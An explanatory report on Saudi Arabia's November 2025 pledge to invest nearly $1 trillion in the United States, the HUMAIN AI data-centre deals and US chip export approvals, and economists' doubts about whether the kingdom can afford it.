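# Saudi Arabia's November 2025 pledge to invest nearly $1 trillion in the United States, and its AI agreements

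## How a $600 billion commitment became almost $1 trillion, January to November 2025

On 18 November 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia told President Donald Trump in the Oval Office that his country would invest almost $1 trillion in the United States. The pledge replaced a $600 billion commitment from earlier that year. The prince said it would cover AI, among other areas. Between 18 and 20 November the two governments signed an AI partnership, Saudi and American companies announced deals, and the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced AI chips to a Saudi state company. One trillion dollars is roughly Saudi Arabia's entire gross domestic product, according to Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues (2025) in *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive*.

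The crown prince is King Salman's heir, the prime minister and in practice the country's ruler. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund through which the Saudi state does much of its investing. PIF (2026) reported assets of more than $900 billion, up from $150 billion in 2015. The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026) reports that Saudi holdings made up 76 per cent of the portfolio in 2025 and international holdings 20 per cent, or around $180 billion.

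The crown prince launched HUMAIN, the Saudi AI company at the centre of the November deals, on 12 May 2025, the day before Trump's visit to Riyadh. A consultancy working for the PIF in the United States emailed the announcement with a note about the trip. The fund owns HUMAIN and the prince chairs it, according to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). The company's business is building data centres, buying the hardware for them, selling cloud computing and developing AI models, including an Arabic large language model. It needs an export authorisation to get the most advanced American chips, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship controlled goods to a named foreign buyer.

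### The offer of January and the request for more

On 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, Trump told reporters that he had made Saudi Arabia his first foreign trip in 2017 because it had agreed to buy $450 billion worth of American products. He said he would probably go again if it bought another $450 billion or $500 billion worth, adjusted for inflation (Gambrell, 2025, *Saudi crown prince MBS tells Trump that kingdom plans to invest*). The Saudis responded within the week. After Trump and the Saudi crown prince spoke by telephone, the state-run Saudi Press Agency reported that the crown prince intended to broaden "investments and trade" with the United States by $600 billion over four years, and potentially by more (Gambrell, 2025).

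The White House's account of the same call, *Readout of President Donald J. Trump Call with Crown Prince* (2025), mentions trade and the kingdom's international economic ambitions over the next four years, but gives no figure.

On 23 January, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos by video that Saudi Arabia would be investing at least $600 billion in America, and that he would ask the crown prince "to round it out to around $1 trillion" (Trump 2025, *Remarks to the World Economic Forum*). He said he would also ask Saudi Arabia and the OPEC oil cartel to lower the price of oil, the kingdom's main source of income. Trump thus proposed the $1 trillion figure ten months before the crown prince adopted it. The Saudi offer had covered both investment and trade, but Trump mentioned only investment.

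The amount of Saudi money already in the United States depends on which investments are counted. The Saudi finance minister spoke that week of more than $770 billion in existing American investments, according to Semafor's *Trump sets $1 trillion target for Saudi Arabia ties* (2025). The White House later put Saudi direct investment in 2023 at $9.5 billion. Direct investment means owning businesses and property outright or holding a large stake in them, whereas the minister's total presumably also includes government bonds and small shareholdings.

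### What the White House counted in May

Trump began his tour of the Gulf states in Riyadh, where the prince received him at the Royal Court on 13 May 2025 and spoke of "aiming for the trillion". Trump thanked him for buying planes and military equipment, and said that the $600 billion would become a trillion. The prince answered, "We're working on that, sir," according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Crown Prince Muhammad bin Salman* (2025).

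The figures given at an investment conference the same day were inconsistent. The Saudi Gazette's *Al-Falih* (2025) reports that the Saudi investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, spoke of investing $600 billion in the United States over four years. In his speech, the crown prince used the same figure for something less definite, the volume of "partnership opportunities" between the two countries, and valued the agreements unveiled at the conference at $300 billion (Saudi Gazette, *Crown Prince*, 2025). Dlouhy and colleagues noted that both leaders were claiming $1 trillion, while signs in the hall put the deals at just over $300 billion.

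The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) described a Saudi commitment "to invest in the United States" and listed the first deals.

| Item in the May 2025 fact sheet | $ billion | What kind of transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Arms and military services from US firms | 142 (nearly) | Saudi purchase |
| GE Vernova gas turbines and energy equipment | 14.2 | Saudi purchase |
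| Boeing 737-8 aircraft for the Saudi lessor AviLease | 4.8 | Saudi purchase |
| Work by Hill International, Jacobs, Parsons and AECOM on Saudi building projects | 2 | Saudi purchase |
| Technology spending by Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber | 80 | Investment "in both countries", mostly by US companies |
| AI data centres and energy infrastructure by the Saudi firm DataVolt | 20 | Saudi investment in the US |
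| Three funds for energy, aerospace and defence, and sport | 14 | Investment with "a strong emphasis" on the US |
| Shamekh IV Solutions, including a Michigan plant for intravenous fluids | 5.8 | Saudi investment, at least partly in the US |
| **Total** | **282.8** | |

Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025) arrived at the same $282.8 billion, and Ivanova's *Saudi Arabia’s $600 billion promise to the U.S* (2025) arrived at $282 billion. Both totals are less than half of the $600 billion headline figure. The White House attributed the rest to "many other deals" and declined to give Axios more detail.

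Saudi purchases of American goods and services make up $163 billion, or 58 per cent, of what the White House itemised. Saudi investment in the United States comes to about $40 billion, even counting the three funds and the whole Shamekh sum as American investments. The remaining $80 billion comes largely from American companies, and some of it is for spending in Saudi Arabia. DataVolt appears in that group and on its own line, so part of its $20 billion may be counted twice.

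Arms sales made up half of the itemised money, and the arms figure was itself uncertain. The White House described sales "that we intend to complete" in five broad categories, and Axios put the package at nearly double the kingdom's 2025 defence budget. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned in *The “Largest Defense Cooperation Agreement in U.S. History” May Not Add Up* that the eventual result could be much smaller than the announcement, as with the Saudi defence pact from Trump's first term. Tim Callen, a former International Monetary Fund official quoted by Ivanova, judged that the $450 billion in exports Trump said he had won in 2017 was nowhere near reality.

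In the same fact sheet, the White House reported that goods trade between the two countries totaled $25.9 billion in 2024. Spread over four years, $600 billion would be $150 billion a year, nearly six times as much.

### The Oval Office exchange

In November, the prince visited the United States for the first time since 2018. Trump opened their meeting by thanking him for the $600 billion, which he described as money for plants, companies and Wall Street. "We can count on $600 billion," Trump said, according to the Senate Democrats' text, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia* (2025). He said it might become $1 trillion because the prince was his friend, "but I'm going to have to work on him".

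Without being pressed, the prince said in his first remarks that "today and tomorrow" the Saudis would announce an increase from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, of "real investment and real opportunity". He said the agreements they were signing in technology, AI, materials and magnets would create the openings for it. Trump asked whether he was really saying that the $600 billion would now be $1 trillion. The prince replied "Definitely", because the agreements would facilitate it. (The Senate Democrats' copy runs this reply into Trump's question; CNN's *Trump Meets With Saudi Crown Prince At White House* (2025) assigns it to the prince, which is the only reading that makes sense.) It is less clear whether Trump was surprised. A few minutes later he said he was glad the prince had "got that out", since he had not wanted to announce it himself, but he later insisted that the prince had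 not told him beforehand.

A reporter then asked whether the kingdom could sustain this investment with oil prices in the mid-$60s. Fitzgerald noted in *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy* that Brent crude, the international benchmark, stood at about $65 a barrel, down some 15 per cent since the start of the year.

The prince replied that Saudi Arabia was not creating "fake opportunities" to please America or Trump. (The word "fake" is in CNN's transcript but missing from the Senate Democrats' version, which makes his point unclear.) He said the opportunities were real and gave AI and chips as an example. Saudi Arabia had a huge need for computing power, he said, and in the short term would spend around $50 billion on semiconductors "for our needs in Saudi Arabia". The agreement with Washington would let it direct that spending to America. In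 the long term it would spend hundreds of billions of dollars. He said this fitted both the kingdom's needs and its investment strategy.

Later in the session, another journalist asked how AI cooperation would serve Vision 2030, the Saudi programme for reducing dependence on oil. The prince said that one of Saudi Arabia's long-term problems was a shortage of workers, and that it had already been drawing in large numbers of migrants. To keep GDP growing, he said, the country would need "a lot of computing power to replace jobs", and he wanted to link that demand to the American private sector and supply it from America. Asked how much he expected from cooperation in AI, he said there was "no limit".

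This answer about oil is incomplete because it explains why Saudi Arabia would want the chips but not how it would pay for them. Economists had doubted since the spring that the country could raise that much money. Still, the answer is the fullest description anyone gave that day of the AI part of the pledge. It describes a very large order for American hardware to run in Saudi Arabia.

At the same press session, an ABC News reporter asked Trump whether his family's business in Saudi Arabia was a conflict of interest. The reporter also confronted the prince with the US intelligence finding on Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018. The CIA had concluded that the prince approved the killing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump defends Saudi crown prince over question about killing of Khashoggi* (2025). Trump said that he had left the family business, that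 it had done "very little with Saudi Arabia", and that the prince "knew nothing" about the killing. The prince called the killing painful and "a huge mistake", and said that his government had investigated it and changed its system so that it would not happen again.

During the visit, the two leaders also signed a defence agreement, though apparently not the ratified treaty Riyadh had first sought, and Trump approved future sales of F-35 fighter jets, of which the Saudis had requested 48, according to Al-Monitor (2025). The governments declared their negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation complete, signed a framework on critical minerals and agreed on the sale of nearly 300 American tanks.

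### Investment, purchases and inward investment

The White House described the pledge quite differently from the prince. Its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), describes the nearly $1 trillion as an investment commitment "into U.S. infrastructure, technology, and industry" that "will flow directly into American communities". Chips that HUMAIN installs in a Saudi data centre do not fit that description.

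When DataVolt builds a data centre in the United States, it counts as investment there because Saudi money pays for an asset that the Saudi side owns and hopes to earn a return on. When Saudi Arabia buys fighter jets or semiconductors from American companies and takes them home, the sellers gain revenue and may hire people, but economists would call the purchase an American export. The prince's $50 billion belongs in this category. An American firm that buys into a Saudi gas plant sends capital out of the United States. For Saudi Arabia, this is inward investment, which the kingdom badly wants. It hopes to attract $100 billion of it a year by 2030 and managed $20.7 billion in 2024, according to Dlouhy and colleagues.

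Even true investment in the United States does not always fund anything new. For example, the PIF and its partners had agreed to buy the American video-game company Electronic Arts for $55 billion, and in such a takeover the money goes to the existing shareholders.

The Saudi investment ministry mixed all of these in the tally it released on 19 November, the day of the US-Saudi Investment Forum at the Kennedy Center in Washington. *Saudi-US Investment Deals Worth US $575 Billion to Reshape the Future Economy* (PR Newswire, 2025) adds $307 billion of agreements from May to $267 billion of new ones and calls the total "investments and commercial agreements". The total includes $133 billion of defence and aerospace deals, which are largely purchases, and an $11 billion investment in gas processing at Jafurah in Saudi Arabia, led by a unit of the American asset manager BlackRock. The ministry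 listed the Electronic Arts takeover under entertainment and gaming, a sector it valued at only $28.7 billion, and did not explain the discrepancy. Its sector totals add up to about $420 billion, which leaves about $155 billion unassigned.

The ministry did separate the two main kinds of spending when it described the PIF's record. It wrote that the fund had put about $170 billion into the American economy since 2017, including $110 billion in investment and $58 billion in procurement. That eight-year total from the kingdom's largest investor abroad is about a sixth of the pledge.

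Trump said at the forum that companies were signing $270 billion in "agreements and sales" that day. He also said he had just asked the prince backstage to raise the Saudi pledge to $1.5 trillion (Trump, *Remarks at the United States-Saudi Investment Forum*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says $270 Billion in Deals Being Signed at US-Saudi Forum* (2025) reported that no full list of the deals was immediately available.

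No one published a schedule for the almost $1 trillion, whereas the $600 billion commitment of January had a four-year term, which Al-Falih repeated in May. One of the documents that the governments signed on 18 November concerned Saudi investments, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US sign agreements to deepen strategic partnership* (2025), but neither the prince in the Oval Office nor the White House in its fact sheet gave a deadline for the spending or a breakdown of how much would go to AI or anything else.

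## The AI agreements and the chip export approvals, 18 to 20 November 2025

### The Strategic AI Partnership

The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic AI Partnership during the crown prince's visit. In a joint statement on 19 November, they said it covers AI applications and infrastructure, the supply of advanced semiconductors, "building national capabilities" (presumably training and local expertise) and more investment between the two countries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* quotes the statement almost in full.

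Saudi Arabia would contribute land, energy and a convenient location, and the United States would contribute its technology companies. Together they would build "AI technology clusters" to serve customers in the kingdom, the region and the rest of the world. The ministers mentioned health, education, energy, mining and transport as industries that might benefit. They did not describe any projects in the United States.

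The joint statement contains no quantities, dates or sums of money. It also has no security terms, although chip supply is the first item on its list. The text of the agreement does not appear to be public. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) reports that the White House told a reporter it had no further details to give about its AI Memorandum of Understanding. The White House fact sheet describes the memorandum's content in one sentence, as giving the kingdom access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

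The announcements don't make clear whether the partnership and the memorandum are the same document. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, treats them as two in AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, dating the memorandum to 18 November and the partnership to the next day. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) also dates the ministers' signing to Wednesday 19 November. However, Zawya's *Strategic AI partnership to leverage US tech ecosystem* reports that the same two ministers signed on Tuesday 18 November, alongside the leaders' meeting. The Washington Examiner's *Musk plans Saudi data center as part of Trump strategy* reports that the crown prince signed the memorandum with Trump.

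The memorandum and the partnership are probably one document with two names. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia secures access to cutting-edge American AI systems under strategic agreement* (2025) applies the White House's description of the memorandum to the partnership. Arab News' *The full list of Saudi-US deals clinched in Washington* includes only one AI document among the government agreements, a "strategic memorandum of understanding". The Wednesday date may be the date of the joint statement. If the two are the same document, the partnership is a statement of intent, which usually creates no enforceable duty to supply or buy chips.

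### HUMAIN's deals at the US-Saudi Investment Forum

The $270 billion in deals that Trump cited at the forum covers every industry. HUMAIN's part of that total cannot be calculated, because the company and its partners gave almost no prices. The one new sum in their main announcements was a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video-generation models. HUMAIN led the round but did not disclose how much it contributed.

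The table gives the terms of HUMAIN's deals from the companies' announcements: HUMAIN (2025) on Nvidia, HUMAIN (2025) on xAI, HUMAIN (2025) on Global AI, AMD (2025), Qualcomm (2025), Luma AI and Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). The starting sizes for xAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, come from Jones's *MBS’ visit heralds in tech deals* (2025).

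| Partner | Size | Location | Timing | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 50 MW, with the aim of 500 MW or more | Saudi Arabia | No dates | Signed framework agreement |
| Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer | Up to 600,000 chips | Saudi Arabia and the US, no split given | Three years | Plans |
| Global AI, a New York data-centre company | Not given | United States | No dates | Partnership, with plans for a campus |
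| AMD (chips) and Cisco (networking) | 100 MW, rising to as much as 1 GW | Saudi Arabia | Start in 2026, 1 GW by 2030 | Plans for a joint venture |
| AWS | Up to 150,000 chips; 100 MW, with the aim of 1 GW | Riyadh | No dates | Plans |
| Qualcomm (chips) | 200 MW and an engineering centre | Saudi Arabia, with the centre in Riyadh | Centre in December 2025, data centres from 2026 | Plans that build on an earlier collaboration |
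| Luma AI | $900 million funding round | United States | November 2025 | Money raised |
| Luma AI | 2 GW cluster, "Project Halo" | Saudi Arabia | No dates | Luma to be a customer once HUMAIN builds it |

Most of these agreements are plans. Even the xAI document is a framework agreement, which companies normally follow with detailed contracts. AMD warned investors that the formation of its joint venture was a forward-looking statement, and that export regulations, among other things, could change the outcome. The firmest commitments involve Luma. It had raised its money and contracted to buy all of the first 100 MW of the AMD and Cisco venture, according to Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025).

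Musk announced the xAI project on stage beside Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He said it would be 500 MW, ten times what Jones reports for the first stage. The first cluster would use about 18,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), which HUMAIN had announced earlier in the year. HUMAIN and xAI also agreed to spread xAI's Grok models across Saudi government and business. Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia* cites a *New York Times* report that doubts over Saudi access to American chips had held up the agreement.

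The Nvidia figure probably overlaps with other rows of the table, since HUMAIN described the xAI, Global AI and AWS projects as parts of its expanded work with Nvidia. In May, HUMAIN planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs over five years, all in Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. In November, it shortened the schedule to three years and added the United States.

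HUMAIN described the 150,000 chips in the AWS deal as Nvidia GPUs, whereas Amazon wrote that they would also include its own Trainium chips. Amazon is more likely to be right, since it will run the site. Amazon also mentioned a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia, but that plan dates from May and is not new money.

If fully built, the Saudi sites would total 4.7 GW, excluding the Nvidia row. Some of this capacity is probably counted twice, because Luma is listed both as the main customer of Project Halo and as the buyer of AMD and Cisco's first data centre. The first stages of the xAI, AWS and AMD projects total only 250 MW.

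That week, Adobe (2025) also announced a partnership with HUMAIN on generative AI for Arabic speakers, which would run partly on Qualcomm hardware. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, a government body, signed seven agreements with American technology companies the same week, according to Arab News' *SDAIA signs seven major US technology partnerships* (2025).

Very little of this is Saudi investment in the United States. The clearest example is the Global AI campus, for which the partners gave no site, size or cost. An unknown part of the Nvidia plan would also go to American data centres. Martin (2025) reported in *Saudi firm backs US AI startup’s $900 million fundraise* that the Luma round put Saudi money into an American company, on the understanding that a large part of the company's data infrastructure would move to Saudi Arabia. AMD and Cisco would be founding investors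 in their venture, so some American capital would flow to Saudi Arabia. Boak (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the trillion-dollar pledge as largely about turning the kingdom into an AI data hub. That is a fair description of the AI deals, but too broad for the whole pledge, which also covered arms, energy and minerals.

### The chip approval and the rules behind it

Almost all of the Saudi projects depended on permission from Washington. On 19 November the US Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced chips to HUMAIN and to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* sets the limit at "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) confirms that this limit applies to each company and is measured in computing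 power. HUMAIN could therefore presumably use some of its allowance on chips from AMD or another American supplier.

The need for permission goes back to the Biden administration. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and officials worried that Chinese buyers would get them through other countries. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and dozens of other countries. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier, where each country had a basic limit through 2027 of about 50,000 of the leading GPUs of the time. Companies that met strict security standards could get more.

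The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in Riyadh, that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which companies did not yet have to comply with. The older licence requirement remained, so the Gulf deals of that week still needed approval. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* puts those deals at tens of billions of dollars. The deals then moved slowly. AGSI's Mogielnicki mentions China's role in the region and resistance inside the US government as explanations. In October there were reports of approvals for the UAE, but these were for American customers operating there.

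The November decision reversed a policy of restraint but did not change the underlying rule, so HUMAIN would still need a new authorisation for anything above its limit.

The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It wrote that its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This wording suggests the details were still under discussion when the department announced the approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, called the conditions a "vague mandate" in a January 2026 memo. Soliman, who supports the exports, wanted public standards for the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and the prevention of leaks to restricted countries, so that American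 companies would know the requirements before investing. He also asked for a defined period between approval and delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives.

### The argument over exporting the chips

The Commerce Department justified the approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance". The reasoning is that countries that build their data centres with American chips will also come to rely on American software and cloud services, and will be less inclined to buy from China. The Chinese company Huawei already offers cloud services in Saudi Arabia, as a reference in CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* indicates. Soliman adds that the United States needs more computing power than China and should build some of it with allies. American companies could also use Gulf data centres to serve customers in Asia and Africa.

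The strength of this case depends partly on what Saudi Arabia could have bought instead. Chinese chipmakers were struggling to meet demand at home in 2025, so they probably could not have supplied HUMAIN on the scale it wanted. The argument is stronger over the longer term, because customers who have built their systems around one supplier's chips and software find it expensive to switch.

The oldest objection is diversion, in which a buyer resells or smuggles chips to China. This is a problem with small shipments but seems manageable here, because GB300s usually come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne, and inspectors can visit a known site and count them.

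Remote access is harder to police, because a Chinese company could rent computing power in Riyadh over the internet and train its models there without any chip leaving the building. To prevent this, HUMAIN would have to find out who its customers are and who owns them, and American officials would need a way to check. It is unknown whether the Commerce Department's reporting requirements go this far. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed judging the Gulf deals Trump made in May partly by whether he had used America's considerable leverage to minimise the risks. Outsiders cannot apply that test to the November approvals without seeing the conditions.

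Critics also worry that American companies will move computing power abroad, under another government's authority, when they would otherwise have built it at home. Luma's agreement is direct evidence that this can happen. But the amounts Washington had approved were small. In its announcement with HUMAIN, xAI said it already had 200,000 GPUs in its Colossus supercomputer in the United States. HUMAIN's limit of 35,000 is less than a fifth of that, although its chips would be newer and faster.

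The small size of the approval may have been deliberate. Mogielnicki asks whether the two governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or whether Washington was offering a modest amount to keep its leverage. Approving chips in stages has a good argument behind it, because American officials can refuse the next batch if Saudi Arabia breaks the conditions, but this only works if they are willing to refuse.

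### Licensed chips and planned chips

HUMAIN's limit of 35,000 is about 6 per cent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it planned to install, if the limit counts single GPUs. But "GB300" can also mean a module that combines one conventional processor with two GPUs. If the Commerce Department meant modules, HUMAIN could import 70,000 GPUs, or about 12 per cent of the plan. The lower figure is at least as likely, because the department wrote of "chips" and HUMAIN uses "GB300 GPUs" for single GPUs.

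Both percentages understate the licensed share of the chips planned for Saudi Arabia, because chips for American data centres need no export authorisation. If half of the 600,000 stayed in the United States, for example, the approval would cover 12 or 23 per cent of the rest.

Soliman's memo offers another way to measure the approval. He estimates that 1 GW of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, which means that 35,000 chips would occupy about 70 MW. This is enough for the first stage of the xAI site, at 50 MW, with some left over. It is not enough for the 250 MW in the opening stages of the xAI, AWS and AMD projects together, even if the true number of GPUs is 70,000. (This is only a rough comparison, because AMD's and Amazon's chips differ from Nvidia's in power use and performance.)

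Press reports valued 35,000 of the chips at about $1 billion, or just under $29,000 each. At that price, 600,000 would cost about $17 billion, roughly a third of the $50 billion that the crown prince said his country would spend on semiconductors in the short term. If the $1 billion was for modules with two GPUs each, 600,000 GPUs would cost about $8.6 billion. Networking equipment and complete servers would add to the cost, and HUMAIN also planned to buy from AMD and Qualcomm. Even so, reaching $50 billion would require either a much broader definition of semiconductors or far larger orders than HUMAIN had announced. The chips that Washington had approved would account for only about 2 per cent of the $50 billion.

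## Whether Saudi Arabia could afford it: the doubts of 2025 and early 2026

Saudi Arabia could easily afford the chips that Washington had licensed, which cost about $1 billion. The pledge was roughly a thousand times larger. Most of the economists who commented on it, or on the $600 billion commitment before it, thought the kingdom could not raise the money within a few years.

### The pledge and the size of the Saudi economy

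Tim Callen, in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*, made the fullest comparison after the November meeting. He concluded that the pledge would be "extremely difficult to achieve", even over several years.

| Measure | Size ($ billion) | $1 trillion in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi economic output (2025 GDP forecast) | 1,230 | 80 per cent |
| Annual capital investment in the Saudi economy | 370 | About three times |
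| Annual Saudi oil exports | 210 | Nearly five times |
| Annual US exports of goods and services to Saudi Arabia | 26 | About 40 times |
| Saudi Arabia's foreign assets | 1,600 | About two-thirds |
| The PIF's total assets | About 1,000 | All of them |
| The central bank's foreign exchange reserves | 450 | More than twice |

The last three rows overlap, because the country's foreign assets include the central bank's reserves and whatever the PIF owns abroad.

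In May, Callen had called $1 trillion close to a full year of GDP. His lower figure of 80 per cent mostly reflects a change in how the Saudi statistics agency measures GDP. The change, made that month, raised the agency's estimate of 2024 GDP by 14 per cent, according to the International Monetary Fund's annual review of the economy, *2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025).

The pledge would be harder to meet on a shorter deadline, and the crown prince gave none. Over four years, the term of the original $600 billion pledge, it comes to $250 billion a year, more than the kingdom earns from all its oil exports. Over ten years it comes to $100 billion a year, nearly half of its oil export earnings. Gause (2025), in *Trump-MBS summit*, thought the prince was clever not to set a timetable, and wrote that the time frame might be "measured in decades rather than years".

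A rough calculation supports him. The United States exports $26 billion a year to Saudi Arabia. The PIF's American investments since 2017 average about $14 billion a year, excluding its procurement to avoid counting exports twice. At that combined rate of $40 billion a year, the total would reach $1 trillion in 25 years. To reach it in ten, the Saudis would have to spend two and a half times as much each year.

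Several of the best-known criticisms date from May 2025 and concern the $600 billion commitment or Trump's request for $1 trillion. Paul Donovan, chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, described the $600 billion plan as having "a fanfare of spin" and saw no reason to change his economic forecasts. Maya Senussi of Oxford Economics expected only part of the pledges to materialise within four years (Ivanova quotes both). Callen said that month that $1 trillion of new trade and investment in four years was "not going to happen" (Martin and Fattah, *Trump faces US$2 bil hurdle to win money from Saudi prince*). These criticisms apply less directly to the November pledge, which was larger but much harder to break because it had no deadline.

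### Deficits and the price of oil

The main economic argument against the pledge concerns the current account. This is the balance between what a country earns from the rest of the world, mainly through exports, and what it pays out, mainly for imports and, in the Saudi case, through the money foreign workers send home. A country with a surplus accumulates foreign assets, which is how Saudi Arabia came to own so many US government bonds. A country with a deficit has to borrow or sell something it already owns to buy new foreign assets.

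Saudi Arabia had a surplus of 12.1 per cent of GDP in 2022, when its oil exports sold for an average of $101 a barrel. By 2024 it had a small deficit. In August 2025 the IMF forecast deficits for every year to 2030, peaking at 3.4 per cent of GDP in 2027. The IMF (2026) put the 2025 deficit at 2.6 per cent, or about $32 billion. If the pledge were spread evenly over four years, even the 2022 surplus of roughly $150 billion would have covered only 60 per cent of one year's spending.

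Ziad Daoud, chief emerging markets economist at Bloomberg Economics, said in May that Saudi Arabia "has become an importer of capital", probably until at least 2030. He concluded that the kingdom "can't deliver" the $1 trillion Trump had requested, Martin and Fattah reported. Sergie (2025), in *Saudi wealth does have a bottom. Trump is about to find it*, made a similar point on the day of the White House meeting, before taking account of the new pledge. He wrote that the kingdom now wanted to import American goods and services rather than hold its assets in the United States.

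This argument is strong, but it doesn't fully support Daoud's conclusion. The United States also imports capital, yet American companies invest enormous sums abroad. A deficit country can do the same as long as foreigners will lend to it or invest in it. But while it runs a deficit, Saudi Arabia can't invest more abroad, on balance, than foreigners invest in Saudi Arabia.

The government's budget is in deficit too. Economists often measure the strain by the break-even oil price, at which the government's revenue would cover its spending. Bloomberg Economics put it at $96 a barrel in May 2025, or $113 with the PIF's domestic projects included. MUFG Research later gave $92.30. Brent crude was trading at about $65 when the prince visited Washington. The government had planned for a 2025 deficit of 2.3 per cent of GDP, then raised its forecast to 5.3 per cent. According to the IMF, the actual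 deficit was 5.8 per cent, or about $71 billion.

Ellen Wald, an energy consultant who wrote a book on the Saudi oil industry, thinks analysts give the break-even price too much attention. "Saudi Arabia doesn't need to balance its budget," she said in Middle East Eye's *Why Saudi Arabia can spend more money than it makes*, also in May. She is right that a government can spend for years with oil below the break-even price if lenders trust it. But it then has to borrow or draw on savings to fund its existing plans before it spends anything extra in America.

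Those plans are expensive. Martin and Fattah put the likely cost of Vision 2030 at close to $2 trillion. Most of that is for Neom, a new city and region in the north-west. The Saudis estimated its cost at $500 billion when they announced it in 2017, but it could exceed $1.5 trillion if they ever complete it. The kingdom has also agreed to host the World Expo in 2030 and the men's football World Cup in 2034. The IMF expected the PIF alone to put at least $40 billion a year into the domestic economy.

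The government has been cutting back. By January 2026 it had indefinitely postponed the 2029 Asian Winter Games, planned for a mountain resort in Neom. Observers mostly took the cuts as a sign that money was short, although in principle they free money for the United States. Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America called the November pledge "as much performance as substance". He argued that Vision 2030 was absorbing much of the money that might have gone to the United States, and that a government already in deficit was less likely to borrow for investments overseas. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy said that Saudi Arabia needed oil at $100 and that "crisis" was a fair word for its situation. Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia’s economic challenges raise doubts about commitments to U.S* quotes both men, who were speaking before the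 Iran war pushed oil prices up.

Saudi Arabia was short of spare cash for its ambitions, but it could still pay its bills, so "crisis" seems too strong a word. The economy grew by 4.6 per cent in 2025, and public debt at the end of the year was only 31.8 per cent of GDP.

### The Public Investment Fund's cash and its American holdings

The PIF would normally make the kind of investments the prince promised. In the week of the pledge, Rob Copeland and Vivian Nereim reported in the *New York Times* that the fund was running low on cash. According to Firstpost's *Saudi prince promised Trump to invest $1 tn in US* (2025), which relays their account, much of the PIF's portfolio is in assets that are hard to sell and have no public valuation. People close to the matter said the fund's representatives had begun telling international investors that it could hardly allocate any more money for the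 foreseeable future.

Marwan Bakrali, a spokesman for the fund, replied that it had $60 billion in cash and similar financial instruments, and called the fund "very liquid by regional standards". Both accounts could be true, because the fund could hold $60 billion and already have plans for all of it. That sum would cover only 18 months of the domestic investment that the IMF expected, or about three months of the pledge if it were spread over four years.

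The shortage was not new. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Financing Saudi Arabia's Ambitious Reforms* described the PIF's cash reserves as depleted after the end of 2023. The value of the fund's American shares fell from $35.2 billion to $20.6 billion in the last quarter of that year, partly because of losses at the electric-car maker Lucid and partly because of share sales.

By the end of September 2025, the fund's American shares were worth $19.4 billion, down from $23.8 billion three months earlier and a peak of $56 billion in 2021, according to Semafor's *PIF reduces US stock holdings ahead of crown prince’s DC visit* (2025). Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF’s US Stock Holdings Decline to 2021 Low* (2025) reported that the fund had sold all its shares in almost a dozen companies that quarter, including Pinterest and the industrial gas firm Linde. After the sales, it held only six US stocks.

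The same fund claimed to have put $170 billion into the American economy, but that total and the earlier figure measure different things. Callen's *The Ties That Bind* gives a third figure, for the country as a whole, which measures something different again.

| Amount | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $19.4 billion | PIF | Value of its US-listed shares at the end of September 2025 |
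| $170 billion | PIF | Investments, procurement and partnerships since 2017, added together |
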